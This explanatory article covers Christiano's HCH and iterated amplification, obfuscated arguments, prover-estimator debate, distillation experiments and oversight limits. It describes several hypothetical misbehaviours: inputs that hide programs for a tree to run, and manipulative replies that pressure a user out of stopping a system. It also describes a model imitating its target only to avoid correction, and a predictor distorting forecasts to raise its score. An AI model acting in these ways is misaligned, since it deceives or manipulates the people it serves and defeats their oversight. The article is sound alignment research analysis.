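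Meta-execution is Christiano's scheme for working with small pieces, in which nodes pass data along as pointers. It aims to achieve security amplification, which means making the whole system harder to fool than the people in it.

Small pieces also limit what a node can understand. "That's just what I needed" may express thanks or annoyance, and a node can't tell which without knowing what happened before. If it can't see that context, it has to ask more small questions. William Saunders's prize-winning post was about this restriction, which makes the tree work out in explicit steps much of what a person grasps at a glance.

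Langlois argued that showing each node only a small part of the input would not protect the whole system. The meta-execution framework is Turing complete because pointers can store a Turing machine's tape, so it can carry out any computation. An input could therefore describe a program that the nodes run without any node seeing anything suspicious.

Suppose a user asks the tree to process a long document that has lines such as "if the last symbol was A, write B and go to line 7" scattered through it. Each line looks harmless, so the copy of Hugh who receives it follows it. Together the lines form a program written by whoever prepared the document, and the user probably didn't want the tree to run it.

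An attacker can exploit HCH's ability to simulate a Turing machine, which counted as a strength in the theorems on complexity classes. Langlois distinguished the framework from a particular tree built within it. A tree whose nodes refuse to follow instructions found in documents might not run arbitrary programs, even though the framework allows it.

He suspected, however, that any tree useful for general questions would be Turing complete, because computer systems become Turing complete so easily. On common processors, the single instruction that moves data from one place to another is enough for any computation. In an attack called return-oriented programming, an intruder chains together fragments of the program already on the machine, without adding any code. Limiting the tree's resources doesn't solve the problem, since a harmful program may be short.

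Saunders added that designers may have to accept this and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or rarely work. But in that case, narrow views may make the system less secure even though they make each node more secure, because a system whose nodes see so little is less able to detect malicious inputs.

Neither argument proves that security amplification is impossible. A tree could assign some copies to look for programs hidden in its input, and Langlois did not show that they would fail. Christiano thought security amplification might be impossible and listed this among the obstacles that might defeat his approach. Another commenter in the discussion worried that, because the high-bandwidth version looks plausibly safe, policymakers under military or economic pressure might deploy it before anyone had solved the problem of manipulative inputs.

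### Learning to accept correction in small pieces

Langlois also asked why amplification was necessary, rather than training a model directly on the human's values. Langlois reasoned that if the final system is aligned with the human, it must contain those values in some form, and so must every model before it.

One reply was that, with low-bandwidth oversight, the first model can't learn the human's values, because no small piece of a task contains them. It is meant instead to learn corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, and to keep it through each round of amplification. Once the system is capable enough, it should learn its user's values in order to help.

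This relies heavily on corrigibility, which Wei Dai argued may be difficult to learn in small pieces. For example, suppose a user tells the system to stop, and a tree of nodes composes the reply. One node supplies a true sentence about the downsides of stopping, another supplies a true sentence about the benefits of finishing, and a third makes the tone friendly. The user then changes their mind. Whether the reply was helpful advice or pressure depends on what it left out and how it affected the user, and nobody could judge that from a single sentence.

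A supporter would answer that the tree can assign other nodes to check whether the reply is manipulative. Those nodes also need to divide the question, so Hugh must be able to explain what makes a reply manipulative well enough for copies who each see only a small part of the problem to apply his explanation. Most people recognize manipulation better than they can define it. Christiano accepted that corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification.

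### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Nodes can be honest, see everything relevant to their own step, and still approve a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano reported on this problem, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates with human judges and debaters. Even after they had fixed several faults in the rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. According to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post, they had no solution and thought the problem might be an important limit on both debate and iterated amplification.

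The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90. So she splits her claim into three: there is no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. Only the last is false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

A few divisions are enough to find that mistake. But nobody knows a practical way to factor a number hundreds of digits long, although the fast Miller–Rabin test can show that it is composite. Alice and her opponent Bob may therefore both know that her argument contains an error without knowing where it is. If she splits each claim into ten, three times over, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false claim by guessing.

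A judge who checks one of those thousand claims at random will almost always find nothing wrong. That result is very weak evidence for the conclusion, because the argument fails if even one claim is false.

Although HCH has no dishonest debater, a tree that searches for convincing arguments can still select an obfuscated one without anyone intending it, much as it can select a plan that fools its readers. Hugh's copies would then check every step they could and report no error.

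Debaters could avoid obfuscation by writing out the whole argument in steps a human can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short, so debate follows only some branches.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it up. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

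1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
4. The judge's software draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the original claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains points and Bob loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
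5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that. After the final split, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 70%. Alice can gain points by saying his first estimate was too low. Later rounds are worth more points, so an honest Alice wins back any points she lost earlier once Bob has to be consistent with human judgment.

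Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that one must be false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. After another split of this kind it is off by about 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing from an error that neither player can locate.

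The main theorem has a part for each player. It uses d for the number of levels, and ρ for how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are not too sensitive, honest play earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, however Bob plays. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, this holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.
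- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average score to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can earn 1/256 of a point on average. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average to 0.9/256 plus the margin. Training that rewards points should therefore push her towards correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds to it, and Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly.

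That result requires the conditions to hold almost always. With ε = 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, or about 1 in 25,600.

The condition on sensitivity is called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, for every small probability ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Seventeen of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If a conclusion needs all 99 subclaims to be true, one error is enough to reverse it, and ρ is 99. The argument about prime factors needs all its subclaims to be true, as do most mathematical proofs.

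If a true argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it, even when both debaters know the answer. Bob's protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, so instability shouldn't lead the protocol to accept them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with proofs that software can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

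The paper also proves that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't show how to train him. The proof constructs Bob's probabilities with a procedure that needs the true answers at each step, and the paper says nobody could run it. Bob's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on a particular one. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the results given here are from the corrected version of July 2026.

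### What has followed since 2025

Most of the work since then has been theoretical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and gives an answer to each. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is, and if it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters.

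In the example of the 99 studies, suppose Alice is wrong about the majority. At least 17 of the 66 studies she cites must then be flawed or not support the claim, so picking one of the 66 at random exposes a false statement at least a quarter of the time. If there are three levels with the same sensitivity, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/4^3, or 1 in 64. Repeating the process about 300 times raises this to 99%, whereas checking the whole tree would take 99^3, or 970,299, judgments.

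This guarantee holds for every individual question. Honest play is also best for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument, not know which parts are false. Li and colleagues also proved that if a protocol can use human judgment only by asking questions, it can't solve these problems with substantially fewer questions. The stability requirement is therefore not only a weakness of this design, and doing better would require assuming something about how people reach their judgments.

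Two other papers do without the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate may be unrealistic because it needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. In their method, a weak checker questions a single untrusted model. The method requires that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the answers from the human or database it relies on were wrong. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make this more efficient by restoring the model to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. The guarantee fails if the model has storage that the reset doesn't clear.

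Guan and colleagues tested their method on artificial computations built around a classifier of handwritten digits. The checker made a median of about 76 queries to the classifier, while running the largest computation directly took about 67 million. This is encouraging for computations that someone has already written down exactly, but research questions can rarely be written down that way.

There seems to be no published test of prover-estimator debate on language models. The model debate experiments that Li and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024, before the protocol existed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested ordinary debate and found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, which is encouraging for debate in general. But the models sometimes produced more elaborate arguments for the side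 they didn't believe, and a debater can obfuscate just by making an argument too complicated to refute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that judges need to examine very little of a debate, but lists whether this holds for real language models as an open problem.

### What universality would have to guarantee

In both the Chinese Room Bureaucracy and an obfuscated argument, a system's supervisors can't learn something they need to know. Christiano's notion of universality is meant to rule this out. In its early form, universality was a threshold past which people who reflect long enough can reach right answers. A trustworthy tree needs a stronger guarantee that whenever it consults a model or runs a program, it can find out everything relevant that the model or program knows. Barnes and Christiano described the goal of their debate research similarly, as finding a mechanism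 to learn anything a machine-learning model knows.

Christiano later tried to make this precise by comparing beliefs. Roughly, a reasoner is universal if, for any computation it is asked about, its beliefs are at least as well informed as any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to that computation. If a program recommends a plan because the program expects to gain control of a company, a universal tree would know about that expectation and could tell the user.

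The tree could be universal without checking every argument. In the prime-number example, it could ignore Alice's intervals and find out what she knows by running the Miller–Rabin test. The hard cases are those with no such alternative. A model may have learned from millions of examples that a certain molecule is toxic, but be unable to justify that conclusion step by step. The tree would have to learn the same thing from the same examples or find some other way to extract it. Prover-estimator debate doesn't ensure this, because it can reject an argument without discovering what the model knows.

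The guarantee would also have to cover programs hidden in the tree's input. The tree needs to be able to reason about any computation to get the information such a program contains, so making the tree too weak to run these programs would not solve the problem. Its safety would depend on Hugh and his copies recognizing such a program before they act on its output, and nobody has proved that people working on small pieces of a task can do this reliably.

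## Whether training can approximate HCH

Nobody can train a model on HCH's answers, because there are none to record. At most, a developer can collect the answers a real person gives with help from the current model. Training therefore has to approach HCH in stages. Each stage may lose some of the ability or good intentions of the person-and-model team it copies, and any losses carry over to later stages.

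### Three versions that someone could build

In the post that introduced HCH, paulfchristiano also defined three versions that use real algorithms in place of perfect imitation:

- **HCHᴾ** uses a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ** uses a reinforcement learner A, an algorithm that learns to earn high scores. It is A's output when A maximizes the score given by a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
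- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** uses a betting market. It is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

In HCHᴾ, the human's helpers are P's own predictions, including the wrong ones. HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH, for which P would have to estimate what an ideal tree of perfect copies would conclude.

Summing eight numbers requires a tree of seven nodes. If P reproduces Hugh's reply correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any wrong reply makes the total wrong, then HCHᴾ gives the right total with probability 0.95^7, or about 70%. If P could predict HCH with the same reliability, it would be right 95% of the time. But there are no examples of HCH's answers for P to learn from, whereas a developer can record the answers of a real Hugh who has consulted the current model. This is why paulfchristiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions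 but to be easier to build.

In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth described HCHᴾ as the limit of an endless series of models. The first learns to predict Hugh working alone, and each later model must be trained on the one before.

If someone wants a bridge, max-HCHᴬ gives the design Hugh would score highest with help, even if he could never have drawn it, whereas HCHᴾ gives the one he would draw with help. This difference probably explains paulfchristiano's guess that only max-HCHᴬ, the reinforcement version, would be as capable as the algorithm inside it. But A searches for any design that scores well, including bridges that only look safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar method, recursive reward modelling, in which human feedback trains agents to solve simpler subproblems.

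### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks: adding up a function's values over the inputs that match a pattern, applying a permutation many times, evaluating a variable in a chain of definitions, finding the length of the shortest path through a network, and finding the label of a group of connected points.

The permutation task shows how the method climbs. A permutation σ sends each of 64 items to another item, and a question might ask where x ends up after 13 applications. Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the hand-coded algorithm H that stands in for a human does the following:

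1. It asks X where x goes after six applications.
2. It asks X where that item goes after six more.
3. It looks up the last application directly.

H can work out two or three applications by looking them up, so X learns those first. X can then help H with four to seven applications, and after that with eight to fifteen.

X learns from a team that includes X, so the answers it learns from improve whenever X does. X was always slightly less accurate than the team at the same level of difficulty. The team was slightly less accurate than X was one level of difficulty lower, because it needed several correct replies from X at once. H′, the model that learns to predict H's decisions, also had to keep training because X's replies kept changing. To make training steadier, Christiano and colleagues built the team from an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one.

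"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compares iterated amplification with training a model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower, although each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification called H, the expert that shows how to split questions, only 6,000 times for the task that was easiest to split and 24,000 times for the hardest, because learning how to split a question is much easier than learning all the answers.

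The hardest task was finding the shortest path. H's method was partly circular, because to find the first step from x towards y, H asked X that same question. H sometimes compared the reply with a random neighbour of x and kept whichever X judged to be closer to y. X's early replies were useless, but comparing them with random neighbours gradually improved them. A circular question can have several consistent answers, so it matters that H could also check the network directly.

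All five tasks allowed checks of this kind. When H asked a basic question, such as whether two points were connected, it received the correct answer from the environment instead of from X. Someone judging an economic policy can look up far fewer of the facts that matter. Because H was a program, the experiments gave no evidence that people can split real tasks, or that a model can learn the messier ways people would split them. The training questions already covered every subquestion H might ask, whereas a developer with a real task would have to arrange that coverage. X was a small model trained on puzzles, so the experiments could not show whether a more capable model would develop goals of its own.

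### Training on one's own answers

The closest recent experiment involves no human and does not split tasks. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then answered 17-digit problems, trained on its own answers, moved on to 18 digits, and so on. It reached 100 digits with almost perfect accuracy, without being given a correct answer to any problem longer than 16 digits.

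In iterated amplification, a team answers the harder questions, whereas here the model itself solved problems slightly harder than those it had trained on. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds. Losing even 1% of the remaining accuracy in each round would have left only 43% of the original accuracy, so the actual losses must have been much smaller.

Training went worse on multiplication and mazes. The model's mistakes became training data for the next round, which produced more mistakes, a process Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". They prevented this by filtering the model's answers by length and by majority vote. These filters don't require anyone to know the right answer, but they suit problems with one correct answer in a fixed format. The filters would be much harder to apply to advice about a city's transit system.

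A slight change in a model's character may also be harder to notice than a wrong sum. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misalignment or a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then wrote the training data for its successor, and another language model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait.

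When the successors learned by imitation, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. Only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents showed an increase of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. Increases were also fragile. In one experiment, the trait grew with 24 initial examples but decayed with 26. Traits grew reliably only under continual preference training, in which each model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer that predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

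This is encouraging for imitation, because a small flaw in the first model won't necessarily grow with each round. But good traits could fade in the same way as bad ones. If a model's willingness to accept correction weakens a little each round, the human in the amplified team has to restore it. Roe and colleagues had no human in their loop, so their results don't show whether a human could do this.

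### Copying a team into one model

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a team's ability a single model retains. In the main experiments, five copies of a model debated each problem, and a separate model learned from the reasoning that had led to correct answers. The trained model's performance improved by 4.8% on average and came close to that of the full debate. The average gain was 4–6% on familiar kinds of problems but only 1–3% on unfamiliar ones. Rewarding good intermediate steps produced steadier gains than plain imitation.

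This was a single round of distillation, and Luo and colleagues selected the training examples by comparing them with known answers. *LADDER* (2025) also depends on an external check. A model generates easier versions of a hard problem, practises on them, and is rewarded when a program verifies its answers. This raised accuracy on undergraduate integration problems from 1% to 82%. The sequence of easier questions resembles iterated amplification, but a program judges the answers, which is supposed to be Hugh's job.

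Christiano and colleagues discarded the tree after training, so that X could answer in one step. Recent work suggests a reason to keep it. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained learned to direct the splitting. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) took this further in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, using reinforcement learning to train a model on short tasks in two ways, once by itself and once inside a program that let it send pieces of the input to other model calls.

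By itself, the model often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on long ones. Inside the program, its scores on tasks 2 to 64 times longer stayed close to its training scores. This is probably because each call still received a piece of familiar size, while the model by itself had to handle an input longer than any it had trained on. The ability to split tasks also carried over to new subjects. For example, learning to match texts by writing style helped the system match related mathematics problems.

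Distillation into a single step loses this advantage, because X has to process all at once what the team handled in pieces. If a developer keeps the tree, the model may still stop dividing problems usefully during training. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning stopped producing useful subproblems and went back to solving each problem directly, unless the rules required a minimum number of subproblems. Rewarding only the final answer may therefore remove the steps a supervisor wanted to inspect.

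### Gains and losses over ten rounds

This invented example shows how gains and losses combine. Suppose a single number can represent capability, a team is 1.5 times as capable as one model, and distillation keeps a fraction r of the team's capability. After n rounds, the model's capability is (1.5r)^n times its starting value.

| Share kept by distillation | Change per round | Capability after ten rounds |
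| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | × 1.35 | 20 times the start |
| 80% | × 1.2 | 6.2 times the start |
| 67% (two-thirds) | × 1 | the same |
| 60% | × 0.9 | 0.35 times the start |

The difference between 80% and 60% decides whether the process works. Christiano and colleagues thought that ten copies working together would provide a useful training signal even if they did only 10% better than one. But with a gain that small, each round leaves the model weaker if distillation keeps less than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the team's performance. In practice r isn't constant, because training longer on the same team's answers can usually raise it. The gain from teamwork may also shrink as the easy ways to divide a problem run out.

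A lost skill can return in the next round if the team works it out again, but it is less clear what would restore a lost value. Trustworthiness probably can't be measured as a percentage, but if each round preserved 99% of it, ten rounds would preserve about 90%. At 95% per round, ten rounds would preserve about 60%. Supporters hope that a model roughly willing to accept correction will help people find and repair what is missing, so that small losses shrink instead of adding up. If they are wrong, distillation could gradually destroy the property that makes the method safe.

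### Which errors matter

Yudkowsky objects that imitation has to be exact in the right respects because of what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. His example is the Rubik's Cube program that might also send phone signals. X is the property that is easy to test, here solving the cube, and Y is any hidden extra function. Rewarding a reinforcement learner for X gives it no incentive to leave out Y. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would leave out Y, because its program would contain only what that programmer would have included.

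An inexact imitation may or may not keep this protection, depending on how it differs from the person:

- If it is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, its programs may contain more mistakes. Yudkowsky would still be fairly confident that they contained no hidden signals.
- If its outputs are only numerically close to the person's, he expects the protection to disappear quickly when a capable system chooses where the differences go. For example, a program of 10,000 characters can match the original in 9,999 places and differ in the one that controls a password check.
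- If a human judge can't tell it from the person, that rules out only the extras a human could detect.

A low average error in training therefore does not show that a copy is safe. Yudkowsky also thinks that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than doing the same job well. Building a program that beats the Go master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A faithful imitation of Hugh would thus require a system more capable than Hugh, and developers would have to trust that system before the method had produced anything they could trust.

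Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his approach doesn't rely on it. He wants imperfect copies that make clumsy mistakes but don't pursue harmful aims. He proposed dealing with the X-and-only-X problem in two steps.

The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer examines a model's actions with some access to the computation behind them. Suppose X writes the Rubik's Cube program, and the overseer is a human helped by several copies of a model. A second model, which shares some of X's internal weights, is trained to explain what X is doing. If the program uses memory in an odd pattern, the overseer can ask why. The hope is that the overseer can find out about any hidden function that is represented in X's internal state.

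The second step is to look for situations in which X would behave badly, or for evidence from its internal workings that it never would. This step is needed because a model can pass every check during training and still fail in a rare case nobody tried.

Both steps need an overseer more capable than the model it examines. The first models are weak, and so are the teams built from them, so people would need good tools for inspecting a model's internals from the start. Later overseers would depend on earlier rounds having gone well. Christiano called both steps hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Oversight also has to use little computation. Yudkowsky criticized an earlier idea that compared the predictions of a million separate models. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold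 one would almost certainly be fatal.

### A model that imitates for its own reasons

Two models can give identical answers throughout training but have different goals. One may aim to reproduce what Hugh would say, while the other has learned a different goal, such as gaining influence, and copies Hugh because developers would change it if it didn't. Training that measures only the answers can't distinguish them. The second model will stop copying Hugh when it judges that doing so no longer serves its goal.

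This is a failure of inner alignment, in which a trained model's own goals differ from the target it was trained on. Hubinger suggests checking that a model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the output's later effects. A model that isn't myopic could cause trouble without being hostile. It might give simpler and less useful answers because they make the human who consults it easier to predict, which would reduce its imitation error.

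Hubinger's other safeguards rely on oversight. The amplified human can inspect the model whenever the training target changes, or developers can train the model both to imitate its target and to reduce the amplified human's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model has imitated. But if the model finds a more compact way to produce those targets' answers, it may become stronger than they are, and could then be stronger than the overseer too. Hubinger thinks the model has to find a more compact way for training to be affordable. Even a stronger overseer might fail, because hiding deception may be easier than detecting it.

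Researchers disagree about how likely imitation is to produce such a model. Critics have contested several of the arguments that it would, including one Christiano made in 2016, and point out that these arguments had not been peer-reviewed. None of the experiments on repeated training described above settles the question, because they measured what models wrote, not why they wrote it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

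HCHᴾ predicts a person who reads HCHᴾ's predictions, so its answers affect whether they turn out to be right. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with a bank. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that the bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

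f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these predictions makes itself accurate. Suppose the AI earns a quadratic score, a standard measure that rewards honesty when predictions have no influence. If q = f(p), its expected score is

2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − [p² + (1 − p)²].

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected score |
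| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI scores highest by reporting that a run is certain. That report is less accurate than the other three and makes a run more likely, but it scores higher because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate.

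The result is different if the AI learns only from what happened after its last prediction, without considering how its next one will affect readers. If it starts by predicting 50%, the actual probability is 47.6%, so it predicts 47.6% next time, and its predictions keep falling towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise towards 90%. Its predictions become accurate in both cases, but the starting point determines whether the bank probably survives. Prediction markets also end up close to self-fulfilling predictions if every trader is small, which is relevant to HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

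A model that imitates Hugh's latest answers resembles the AI that learns from the last outcome. If several sets of answers are consistent, the model's early answers may determine which set it reaches. A model that plans for low error in the long run resembles the AI that maximizes its score. As Hubinger feared, it can lower its error by making Hugh more predictable.

Outside the tree, a prediction can also make itself wrong. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a forecast of near-certain victory that leads a candidate's supporters to stay home. In its formula, a candidate who would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning has only about a 64% chance once the forecast is 90%. A deployed model changes its surroundings in the same way, and later models train on data that reflect those changes.

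### How far current models are from imitation

Today's language models start by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. This trains them to imitate millions of people in many situations, rather than one careful person who can consult copies of the same system. Later training moves the models away from what people wrote. According to Roe and colleagues, almost all modern training includes a stage in which models learn to give answers that users, annotators or other models prefer. Many models also practise on tasks with answers that a program can check, as in *LADDER*.

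Reinforcement of this kind brings models closer to max-HCHᴬ than to HCHᴾ, but usually without the assisted human who is supposed to do the scoring. The scorer may instead be a program, such as one that checks an integral, which has no judgment to amplify. Yudkowsky's reason for finding exact imitation promising also barely applies here, because rewarding a model for whatever passes a test is how the X-and-only-X problem arises.

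In 2018, Christiano and colleagues already suspected that in many important applications, developers would turn the amplified team's judgments into rewards and train X to maximize them. If Christiano was right that the prediction version would waste some of its algorithm's ability, developers who insist on imitation will have weaker systems than their competitors. Amplification could still fit into current training if assisted humans did the scoring. But the model would then search for answers that satisfy them, so its safety would depend on informed oversight even more than an imitator's does.
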